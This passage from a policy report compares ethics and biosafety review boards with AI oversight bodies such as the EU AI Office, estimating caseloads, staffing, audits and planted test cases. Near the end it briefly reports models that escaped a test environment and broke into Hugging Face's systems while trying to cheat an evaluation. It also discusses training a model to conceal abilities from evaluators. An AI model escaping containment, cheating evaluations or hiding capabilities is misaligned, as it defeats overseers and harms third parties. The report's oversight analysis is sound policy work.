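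The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Ananth and Scheessele agree that the burden of review should match a study's risk, and they want boards to use the exemptions and expedited reviews they already have. The revised Common Rule took a middle course, exempting more studies but keeping a short check where people could be hurt if participants' answers leaked.

Neither side showed that exempting harmless studies would improve the review of dangerous ones. The National Academies predicted that lighter review would free resources for higher-risk research. Under Kim and colleagues' proposal, someone would still have to decide which studies were minimal risk.

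### Who makes the first sort?

Researchers usually make the first judgment about their own work. An ethics office is supposed to confirm any exemption they claim. But in 1995, according to the National Academies, 33% of boards routinely accepted the researcher's claim, while the rest decided independently. Under the draft biosafety policy, the researcher would first assess the risk and choose the containment, and the delegate or committee would then have to make an independent assessment of the risk.

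The checklist study shows why a count of misclassified studies can mislead. The mistake was legal, and nobody suggested that the checklist had put patients in danger. An audit that counted every wrong label would mix such errors with those that matter for safety, where a researcher or office labels a dangerous study harmless. The 1995 survey recorded who decided on exemptions, not how often they were right. To learn how often researchers misclassify their own studies, an office would need an independent expert to classify the same studies without seeing the researchers' answers.

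Boards can overestimate or underestimate a study's risk. The National Academies worried mostly about boards that sent harmless studies to a full meeting, but noted that a few boards almost never held full reviews and might be underestimating risk. The Academies suggested that offices recheck a sample of exempted studies and rotate who grants exemptions to see whether members agree.

Rechecking a small random sample of exemptions would provide little reassurance. Suppose an office exempts 500 studies a year and five of them are seriously risky. If it rechecks 50 at random, it has a 41% chance of picking at least one of the five. It would have to recheck 225 for a 95% chance. Even then, the second reader would have to notice what the first one missed, usually while working from the same form. Offices could do better by concentrating on exemptions that depended on judgment, such as those based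 on a claim that the questions aren't sensitive.

Vague categories also make the initial sorting harder. Suppose the microbiologist with the glowing *Salmonella* puts her light-producing gene on a plasmid instead of in the bacterium's main DNA. One reader of the NIH draft could decide that a plasmid with a marker gene qualifies for delegated review. Another could decide that the work requires the full committee because it modifies a disease-causing microbe. The draft doesn't make clear which reading is right, and a researcher in a hurry has a reason to prefer the one that leads to a quicker review.

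One respondent to ABSA International's surveys wanted a national online tool, rather than institutions, to set minimum biosafety levels. Researchers would enter facts such as a microbe's mutation rate and its potential to spread through the air. The tool would stop managers from negotiating the level down to save money, and the same answers would produce the same level everywhere. But a researcher who left out a fact or misjudged it could still get the wrong level.

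Delegation can still work with some of these errors, as in the earlier worked example, but only if they are fairly rare. They might not be rare if the most dangerous proposals also looked the most ordinary.

### Why a form may not show the danger

Some proposals look harmless because their parts are harmless, or at least familiar. NIH warns in its draft that a synthetic organism may combine sequences from many sources, so that a reader can't tell which microbes they came from. If a form then asks for the risk group of "the agent", there is no good answer. The draft requires researchers and committees to look up the risk group of each source, work out what each sequence does, and consider whether the sequences could be more dangerous together than apart. They must start by assuming that each sequence will work as it did in its original host.

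This work is slow and needs a specialist. A delegate who clears thirty routine files in an afternoon could easily skip it, especially if the researcher has written "Risk Group 1" at the top. Microbes that don't appear on any list cause similar trouble, since a hurried reader may assume they are safe. NIH's draft specifically forbids that assumption.

The danger can also come from what the researcher does with a microbe. Growing a small flask of a Risk Group 2 bacterium is routine, but spraying it into the air or growing it in large volumes gives it many more chances to infect someone. The draft requires committees to consider such procedures, yet it allows delegated review of work with any unmodified Risk Group 2 microbe and relies on the delegate to notice unusual procedures.

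In other cases the researcher doesn't know about the danger either. The draft would send unclassified viruses from wild animals to NIH, which would close a gap that one of ABSA's respondents complained about. But the draft counts a microbe as animal-borne only if someone reasonably suspects that it can pass to people and make them ill. A laboratory that collects unknown bat viruses may have no evidence either way, so it could truthfully report no known risk on its form.

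Ethics boards have the same difficulty with student projects. Three-quarters of the 47 universities the National Academies checked required undergraduates to submit every research project for review, though most were presumably harmless. The Academies suggested that boards approve an instructor's plans for a whole course and let the instructor check each project. They also gave the example of a student who compares the perception of sober and drunk fraternity members. An exemption for student work would let that experiment through, and the student might describe it on a form as a short test of reaction speed, but an instructor would probably catch the problem by asking how the participants would get drunk.

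## How many cases would a body reviewing AI systems face?

A body that examined AI models one at a time would probably get a few dozen new cases a year, while the busiest ethics boards of 1995 each got about 700 new proposals. But the number depends heavily on what triggers a review and what counts as one case. If every new version, adaptation or experiment counted separately, the body could have more cases than any ethics board.

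### Who reviews AI systems now

As of December 2026, no law in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States requires AI developers to get approval before they train a model, but drug researchers have to wait for an ethics board's approval. Governments can ask AI developers questions and test their models, and the EU can order a model off the market.

The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning broadly capable models that could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplications. A rule triggered by the number of FLOP is called a compute threshold.

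The European Commission's *Article 52* requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that they will pass it. Developers can argue that their model isn't risky despite passing the threshold, and the Commission can label unreported models as risky. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* explains that developers should estimate a model's training computation before the main training run, so the Commission may learn of a model before it is trained. The developer can start training without waiting for a reply.

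The AI Office, part of the Commission, gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A Commission spokesman said in September that it could also withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

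The office sent its first formal questions in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received safety questions and about 20 received copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives a total of more than 30, which roughly fits her figures, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives more than 30 companies for copyright alone.

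The AI Office seems to sort its cases much as an ethics board does. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions. The office can evaluate a model itself if the developer's answers are insufficient, so it can reserve its most intensive reviews for a few models.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI's predecessor signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, so that is about two evaluations a month, though not every evaluation is of a new model. The government has since renamed CAISI,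 and AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its findings. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models with developers' cooperation, and it can't block a release.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised to have an outside auditor or evaluator check its safety controls and to make a board committee responsible for them. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. An auditor could check a company's controls without examining every model, so the accord may create only six cases, one per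 company.

American state laws rely mostly on disclosure. California requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law, and neither law makes developers wait for approval.

### Models above a compute threshold

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that developers probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It thinks another 22 fall below that threshold but can't confidently rule them out. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch calls the Claude estimate speculative.

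Many developers don't publish how much computation they used, so Epoch often estimates it from a model's test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models with known figures, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator that depended on such estimates would have trouble proving that a model near the threshold had crossed it. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so by December 2026 the true count must be higher.

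*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts about 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% chance that the number falls between 103 and 306. It forecasts about 81 models above 10^26 FLOP, with a range of 45 to 148.

They assume that the world's computation for AI grows about fourfold a year and that 30% to 40% of it goes to training models that companies release. They divide that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when each tenfold range of sizes received about ten times as much computation in total as the range below it. Since each model in the higher range also takes about ten times as much computation to train, every range should contain about the same number of models. As the largest models grow, more of these ranges lie above a fixed threshold, so the number of models released above it each year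 rises.

This allows a rough estimate of caseload by year. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest one. The estimate assumes that every tenfold range of training compute gets 15 new models a year, that the largest model of 2025 was Grok-3, which Epoch estimates took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that the largest model's training compute grows 4.1-fold each year.

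| Year | New models above 10^25 FLOP | New models above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 2026 | 34 | 19 | 15 |
| 2027 | 43 | 28 | 15 |
| 2028 | 53 | 38 | 15 |

The columns for the two fixed thresholds add up to about 155 and 95 models over the four years. These totals are reasonably close to Kumar and Manning's medians, although their figure of 165 includes models from before 2025. About a dozen models on Epoch's list appeared in the first half of 2025, which also fits a pace of 25 a year.

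The figure for 2026 is harder to check. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 52.6*, but no list seems to have appeared by December 2026. Virkkunen's figure of 10 companies is consistent with Epoch's list, whose 33 models come from 12 developers. This suggests that the number of large developers hasn't grown sharply, but it doesn't show how many models each has released.

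The number of models that fall under the law could also be lower or higher than these counts. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU wouldn't regulate a model that its developer offers only in China, and that the Act may not cover video generators, which make up three of Epoch's 33 models. But their data include only notable models, and companies that modify a model may have duties of their own.

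A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time. Under the table's assumptions, the largest model of 2028 would take about 3,000 times as much computation as a model that just passes 10^25, but the AI Office would receive notifications about both. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either handle a large number of models or raise such thresholds.

Linking the threshold to the largest model would hold the caseload at about 15 a year, but it could let dangerous models through, because a model doesn't become safer when more powerful ones exist. By 2028, a model would need about 3 × 10^27 FLOP to qualify for review. A model trained with five times as much computation as Grok-3 would not be reviewed, even if it could help someone build a weapon that no 2025 model could help build.

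### Triggers based on revenue or capability

Revenue is easy to check. California places its heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, on developers that use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model and earn more than $500 million a year. But a revenue test alone would exempt few large developers. At least eight of the 12 on Epoch's list earn far more than $500 million, among them Google, Meta, Nvidia and the oil company Aramco. The test would mainly exempt start-ups, which could also train a dangerous model if investors paid for the computation.

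A trigger based on measured capability would track danger more directly. A regulator could fully review any model that can break into computer systems without human help. But someone would first have to test every model that might qualify. If 5 of the 34 models expected in 2026 had dangerous abilities, there would be 5 full reviews but at least 34 rounds of testing, plus tests of smaller models that might have caught up.

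The developers could do that testing, but then they would be classifying their own work, as researchers do when they claim an exemption from ethics review. Testing the public version of a model can also miss some of its capabilities, because its safeguards may make it refuse. NIST reports that, for this reason, developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed.

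### What counts as one case

The EU's way of counting models keeps the number low. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, a model that its original developer keeps training or specializes for some task is still the same model, whether or not it is already on the market. Epoch lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately from GPT-4o, but the EU would count any that share an initial training run as one model.

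A company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Those duties cover only the modification. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others, according to the law firm Freshfields.

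A company that adapted Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, would become responsible for a new model only if it used more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Six of the models on Epoch's list took less than that to train from scratch. Few companies could afford that much computation, so almost no adaptations would reach the AI Office. But a company could remove a model's safeguards with far less computation, and that change could be much more dangerous than a large training run that improved the model's French.

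The table uses the estimate of 34 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026 to show how much the caseload depends on what counts as a case. The rows for versions, adaptations and experiments use invented numbers.

| What counts as one case | Cases in a year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A developer | 10 to 12 | The EU's safety requests and Epoch's list |
| A new model | 34 | The estimate for 2026 |
| A new model and each later version | 170 | Four updates to each model |
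| Any adaptation by another company | 3,400 | 100 companies adapt each model |
| An experiment | 10,000 for each developer | Experiments use 10^26 FLOP in total and 10^22 each |

A body that reviewed each large training run would have a caseload somewhat above the count of new models, because developers abandon some runs and keep other models for their own use. Epoch's list can't include undisclosed models, but the body would learn about them and could object before a developer had spent most of the money.

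A body that counts only new models could miss a later version that gains a dangerous ability. The developer's duties continue for as long as the model is in use, so the AI Office can still ask about an update, but it receives no new notification when one is made. Ethics boards address this by requiring advance approval for every change, which adds many reviews to their caseload. Counting only new models could also give a developer a reason to present a very different system as an update, much as some researchers tried to bundle many projects under one approval.

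Organizations that already review AI work differ in what they count as a case. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, a faculty panel, examines grant proposals, and researchers in participating programs can't receive their money until they complete the process. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, receives thousands of papers a year and sends its ethics reviewers only those that other reviewers flag. Microsoft requires extra review of sensitive uses of AI, such as those that could injure someone or affect access to a job or a loan.

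Stanford's panel, like an ethics board, can change a project before it begins. The NeurIPS reviewers see the work only after it is done, and they depend on someone reading the paper for other reasons to notice a problem. Relying on these readers keeps the caseload small but misses papers whose dangers aren't obvious.

### A few large cases

The busiest ethics boards met for 50 hours in 1995 and averaged about 3 minutes on each full-board proposal. An AI review body that met for as long and had 34 cases a year could discuss each model for about an hour and a half. But reading a file is a small part of reviewing a model. Evaluators must also get access to the model, design tests for it, and work out whether a failure means that the model can't do something or that they prompted it poorly. Virkkunen said that models have become so advanced that they are increasingly difficult to evaluate, and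 that the work needs expertise and enough time.

Scrutiny could weaken even with a small caseload. If an office reviewed every model above 10^25 FLOP with the same resources each year, the time for each model would fall by more than half between 2025 and 2028. Patent examiners refused noticeably fewer applications when their review time fell by about half. AI evaluators would face the same pressure to accept applicants' claims, although reviewing a model is very different from reviewing a patent application.

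Dangerous cases would also be more common than on an ethics board's agenda. If 3 of 34 models were dangerous, reviewers would meet one in about every 11 cases. If only 3 of 3,400 adaptations were dangerous, reviewers would meet fewer than one in 1,000 cases, and people in the search experiments missed many targets when targets were that rare. An office that reviewed every adaptation would need a reliable way to sort them first.

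Developers also have less reason than laboratories to report harmless work just to be safe. A biologist who registers an experiment unnecessarily loses some time, while an AI developer that reports a systemic-risk model takes on costly duties for as long as the model is in use. Developers near the threshold are therefore more likely to underestimate their computation than to send the AI Office many notifications about harmless models.

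## How should AI review bodies be staffed?

An AI review body needs enough specialists to finish a few very long reviews, plus spare capacity for months when several arrive together. It also has to keep routine notifications from using up the specialists' time. The best evidence on how to do this comes from ethics boards, and much of it consists of boards' own accounts of what worked.

### Who works at these bodies now

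The EU AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, which oversees the most powerful models. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Virkkunen gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the safety unit slightly lower, at 36 people, just before the office gained its enforcement powers. A second unit handles regulation and compliance, and the two have 71 people between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

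The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 more posts during 2027, mainly in these two units, if the budget allows. That would bring them to about 110 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued they need at least 200, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish news report, says that overseeing the most powerful models alone will probably take more than 150 people.

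The office has trouble hiring. In 2025 it advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the top AI companies could earn more than $1 million a year. Recruits must be EU citizens, and some applicants took other jobs while waiting months for an answer. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report, says the safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. The 2027 recruits will get one-year contracts that can run for six years at most. Even if all 40 stayed the full six years, the office would have to replace six or seven a year on average.

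The UK AI Security Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Transformer reports that it can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute is larger and richer than the AI Office but, unlike the AI Office, it can't block a release.

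### How many people would the work take?

Suppose an AI review body handles 200 notifications a year at 4 hours each, 20 standard reviews at 150 hours each, and 5 deep reviews at 3,000 hours each. If each employee has 1,500 working hours a year for cases, the body needs about 12.5 people. Each deep review would occupy two people for a year, or ten people for about ten weeks.

The table compares this invented caseload with two others. The second has ten times as many notifications. The third uses real EU numbers where they exist, namely the 34 new models estimated for 2026, the roughly 30 companies that received copyright questions, and the 10 that received safety questions. The third column also assumes that the AI Office follows each set of safety questions with a deep review. The hours per case are guesses in all three columns.

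| Hours in a year | Invented caseload | Ten times as many notifications | EU numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications, 4 hours each | 800 | 8,000 | 136 |
| Standard reviews, 150 hours each | 3,000 | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Deep reviews, 3,000 hours each | 15,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 18,800 | 26,000 | 34,636 |
| Staff needed | 12.5 | 17.3 | 23.1 |

A body that receives 200 notifications spends only about 4% of its hours on them. If it receives 2,000 and hires the extra five people, each deep review still gets its full 3,000 hours. But if it keeps the same staff and handles notifications and standard reviews first, only 7,800 hours remain for deep reviews. Each then gets 1,560 hours, 48% less.

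The loss would be worse if deep reviews were shorter. At 1,000 hours each, the original caseload would need only about six people, who together have 8,800 hours a year. Handling 2,000 notifications would take 8,000 of those hours, leaving too little time to finish even the standard reviews. A surge in notifications therefore disrupts a small office more than a large one.

With the EU numbers, the work needs 23 people and the AI Office's two units have 71, so the office seems to have enough staff, but those 71 have many other duties. According to Mondaq, the office also oversees AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Transformer counts well over 100 responsibilities in all. The number of notifications could also change quickly. If the EU began to require one for each of the 3,400 adaptations in the earlier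 example, reading them would take 13,600 hours, and with fixed staff the time for each deep review would fall by 45%.

These staffing figures also leave no slack, because 10 people doing five deep reviews a year at 3,000 hours each are always busy, and any surprise creates a backlog that never clears. The queue formula for a single reviewer also applies to a team that takes one model at a time. With 12.5 people, a model would wait almost eight months on average before its review began. With 15 people the wait would be about three months, and with 20 about five weeks. Waits would be shorter if developers warned the office of their release dates, because the formula assumes that models arrive at random. But a body that hires for its average workload should still expect long queues. In the EU, where developers don't have to wait for approval, a long queue means that people are using a model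 before the office has finished examining it.

### A separate team for dangerous models

The simplest way to protect deep reviews is to assign them to a team that does nothing else. The AI Office partly does this by having its safety unit handle the most advanced models. The UK is setting up a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

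Universities have split their review boards in similar ways. The HHS Office of Inspector General reported in 1998 that the University of Rochester had replaced a single board, which had 1,700 active studies, with two medical boards, a behavioral board and a dental board. Rochester wanted to share out the work and give each study reviewers who knew its field better. Institutions that split their boards worried about keeping decisions consistent, finding enough qualified members, and whether specialist boards would overlook problems outside their field. The office called these approaches promising, based on its own judgment and that of people who worked on or advised boards. It didn't test whether the new boards caught more faults.

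Giving deep reviews to a separate team also shifts the effect of rising caseloads onto the people who sort the cases. Suppose the body in the illustration reserves 10 people for deep reviews and leaves the other 2.5 for everything else. If notifications rise to 2,000 and the standard reviews keep their 150 hours, each notification gets 24 minutes instead of 4 hours. The deep reviews are as thorough as before, but a dangerous model never gets one if a hurried reader files it as routine, so the body would have to protect the time for sorting too.

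Experts disagree about what such a team should concentrate on. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI urges regulators to focus on the few developers with the most capable models. According to Dagens PS, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns the Commission against spending all its resources on cybersecurity and loss of control, because AI poses many other risks. The AI Office could act on both views by keeping one team for each kind of work. But a model that manipulates its users may look ordinary to a team of cybersecurity experts.

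Preparing files before the specialists see them is cheaper than creating a new team. At Albany Medical Center, two board members and an employee settled questions with the researcher before each meeting. The center told the HHS Office of Inspector General that this halved the length of meetings, raised attendance and left more time for protecting patients. Similarly, the AI Office plans to fill some of its new posts with operations specialists, who will sort incoming messages, chase missing answers and flag missed deadlines, and others with paralegals, who will manage case files. Each hour they save an evaluator is worth more than an hour of their own time, provided that they can recognize which unusual answers an evaluator needs to see.

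### Caps, norms and deadlines

A docket cap limits how many cases a committee takes at one meeting or in one year. The biosafety committee at UMass Dartmouth caps the number of agenda items for each meeting based on how complex they are, how much time members have and how urgently researchers need an answer, and an official can adjust the limit. A flexible cap is better than a fixed number because ten renewals may take less time than one new pathogen project.

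When caseloads are capped, excess cases have to wait. An ethics board can accept that, because researchers can't start until it approves their studies. But if the AI Office capped deep reviews at five a year, the sixth model would go on sale without one. A cap would therefore do more good in a system that required approval before release. It would still have one advantage in the EU. The Commission could see from the list of models waiting for review that the office was short of people, whereas nobody outside the office would notice if staff spent less time on each model.

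A staffing norm sets how much work one person should handle. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that in 1998 neither of the two federal offices overseeing ethics boards gave them a ratio of proposals to reviewers. In the best-known attempt at a norm, *Technical Appendix for The cost of operating institutional review boards (IRBs)*, Wagner, Bhandari and colleagues (2002) estimated the cost of adequate staffing. They allowed each administrative employee 350 actions a year but didn't explain how they chose that number.

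A high-volume institution with 2,780 actions a year and about two administrative staff would need eight if each handled 350 actions. (The published table lists 5.5, but its salary total corresponds to eight.) The yearly cost would rise 59%, from $770,674 to $1,227,802, with most of the increase going to administrative salaries. For a low-volume board with 96 actions, the cost would rise from $76,626 to $117,653.

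The norm would have done little to increase the time members spent on dangerous proposals. Wagner and colleagues calculated how many committees the large institution needed by assuming that each new proposal took 3 minutes of meeting time, the average at the busiest boards in 1995. An institution could therefore meet the definition of adequate staffing by hiring all eight employees and still discuss an experimental drug for only 3 minutes. Any norm based on current practice has this problem if current practice is rushed.

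A limit on the number of cases also makes little sense for AI, where one case might take 4 hours and another 3,000. The body in the illustration has 225 cases a year, so a limit of 350 per person would require less than one full-time employee. The body would need a norm for each kind of case, such as a minimum number of hours for a deep review, with written reasons for closing one early. Reviewers could easily come to treat that minimum as a maximum.

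Deadlines make queues shorter, but their effect on scrutiny depends on what happens when one passes. If a model gets approval automatically after 60 days, an overloaded office will approve models it hasn't finished testing. If the model stays off the market until the office decides, the office's staff shortage will delay the developer, who will lobby for more staff or weaker reviews. Automatic approval would put evaluators in the same position as the patent examiners, whose grant rates rose as their hours fell.

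A deadline also determines how many people must be free at once. A 3,000-hour review takes 12 people two months or 24 people one month. A body with ten evaluators that promised an answer in a month would have to cut the review by more than half. It could reasonably pause the deadline while waiting for the developer to reply, since investigators' slow replies caused most of the extreme delays at one large VA hospital. The AI Office already sets a response deadline for developers in each formal request and can fine them for incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq.

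### Audits and planted cases

None of these measures would show whether a review body was missing dangerous models. Random audits of the cases it treated as low risk would provide some evidence. Suppose 4 of its 200 notifications describe dangerous models that staff filed as routine. If it picks 40 at random and gives each a standard review, it has a 59% chance of picking at least one of the four. Those reviews would take 6,000 hours, so the body would need four more people, increasing its staff by a third. A 20-hour check of each would take only 800 hours but would miss more dangerous models.

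Looking for cases that were never submitted takes little staff time. In the 1990s, the ethics board at the University of California, San Diego searched new publications every week for research on people by local authors. A program matched each paper to the board's records, and the board wrote to the researcher if it found no match. The HHS Office of Inspector General reported that 13 of 132 recent papers had no record of review. The check also led researchers to start sending in their abstracts before the board ran its search. An AI review body could compare its notifications with public model releases and Epoch AI's list in a few days. This would find undeclared models, but it wouldn't show whether the declared ones were safe.

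A review body can directly measure how often its reviewers miss problems by planting test cases. Each year, it could write 20 fictional notifications that understate a model's training computation or hide a dangerous ability in a technical appendix, and mix them with the real ones. If each takes 10 hours to write and 4 to read, the test would take 280 hours a year, less than a fifth of one person's time.

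The result would be rough. If staff missed 6 of the 20 planted notifications, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. If they missed 30 of 100, the range would narrow to between 21% and 40%. But even 20 a year would become informative if several bodies used the same notifications. The bodies could also compare misses in busy and quiet months, which would test the dilution claim in a way that no study of ethics boards has.

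Planting fictional cases also gives reviewers more to find. If 20 of 220 notifications were fictional, about 9% would contain a serious problem, so reviewers would have less reason to expect that everything is fine. In the search experiments, planting helped mainly with the kinds of target that researchers planted, so the body would have to keep changing the faults it plants.

Planting a dangerous model in the deep reviews would be much harder. Someone would have to train a model to conceal an ability, such as breaking into computers, and present it as a developer's new product. Testing one such model a year would take another 3,000 hours, increasing deep-review work by a fifth, and would give only one result. Evaluators in several countries could share the same planted model, splitting the cost of making it and learning which methods found the concealed ability.

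### Could AI do some of the reviewing?

Software was already doing some routine work at ethics boards in the 1990s. The San Diego program made the initial comparison of papers with records, and researchers confirmed or corrected the results. The University of Nebraska's board kept standard comments on a computer, so an administrator could add them to a letter with one keystroke instead of typing a page and a half. In both cases a person could quickly see whether the software had made a mistake.

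A language model could do much more, such as summarizing a notification, comparing it with a developer's earlier ones and listing missing information. If this cut the human time for each notification from 4 hours to 30 minutes, handling 2,000 would take 1,000 hours instead of 8,000. The 7,000 hours saved equal the work of 4.7 people, almost exactly the number that the extra notifications would otherwise require.

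Reviewers might accept the program's answers uncritically. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 30% of dangerous notifications and the program misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 3%. If the reviewer always agrees with the program, they miss 10%, which is still better than the reviewer alone. But the real figures could be worse on the most important cases. A program and a person who read the same form will both tend to miss a danger that the developer left out, and a program tested on past cases may do badly on a new kind of model.

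People can also rely on such tools too little. The clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study dismissed almost all their drug alerts, and reviewers would probably do the same with a program that flagged half of all notifications. If a program instead marked 199 of every 200 notifications as routine, and was nearly always right, reviewers would learn to stop checking.

One safeguard is to let the program send a case to closer review but never clear one by itself. If it wrongly flagged 5% of 2,000 notifications, reading those 100 in full would take a modest 400 hours. Reviewers could also write down their own judgment on a sample of cases before seeing the program's, and the planted notifications could test the reviewer and the program together.

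Letting the program clear most cases would save more time, but the body would then depend on it to catch dangers the program has rarely encountered. A review body would also have to choose its tool carefully, because the companies it oversees make many of the best models. A developer that could test its paperwork on the same program could keep rewriting the paperwork until the program flagged nothing.

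### What more staff can't fix

Expertise may be scarcer than reviewers' time. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the AI Office needs very niche skills and that few people who have them are EU citizens willing to move to Brussels. At least two of the office's staff moved to the UK institute in 2025. According to tportal, the permanent head the Commission appointed to the office's safety unit in January 2026 has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. He may still be a good manager, but his appointment is consistent with a small pool of candidates.

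If only 6 of the 12.5 people in the illustration can run a deep review, the body can do three such reviews a year, however many other staff it hires. Keeping routine work away from those six then matters more. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announces another remedy, a panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. If each gave ten days a year, they would supply about 4,500 hours, equivalent to three staff. The panel could add a missing skill to a review, but it wouldn't provide ten weeks of testing.

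Developers also control most of the evidence. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups and several researchers point out that the law's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check what developers say about their computation and test results. Reviewers who spent twice as long on a developer's safety report still wouldn't find a test the developer had left out. Some of the AI Office's new posts are for specialists in computing hardware and in auditing, who could check such claims, but they would need access to the developer's systems and records. The office can demand access to a model and fine a developer who refuses, so it is better placed to check developers' claims than bodies that depend on a company's cooperation.

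Narrow triggers save time but can miss new dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan reports that the models were trying to cheat on an evaluation. A body that examined models only when they went on sale would have had no reason to look during testing, when the danger arose. Staff would need to spend part of their time studying incidents and thinking about what might go wrong next, and staffing based only on the number of notifications would not allow for that work.

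Broad notification also provides useful information, even if nobody reads most of the notifications closely. A register of models shows which companies exist and how fast they are growing, and after an accident it lets investigators find similar models quickly. According to Mondaq, the AI Office aimed its copyright questions at companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or joined its informal talks, which it could do only because it knew about them. But Takáts's model of bank reports suggests that too many notifications can hide the important ones if officials rely on notifications to decide where to look.

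A body could get most of the benefit by collecting notifications widely and reading only some in full. Suppose it received 2,000, had software check each for missing or inconsistent figures, and spent 4 hours reading each of 200, choosing 100 that looked suspicious and 100 at random. That would take 800 hours, the same as reading all of the original 200. The other 1,800 would stay in the register unread, and some could be dangerous. The random 100 would let the body estimate how many dangerous ones it had missed, but only roughly, because 100 readings could easily miss a problem that affected one notification in a hundred.
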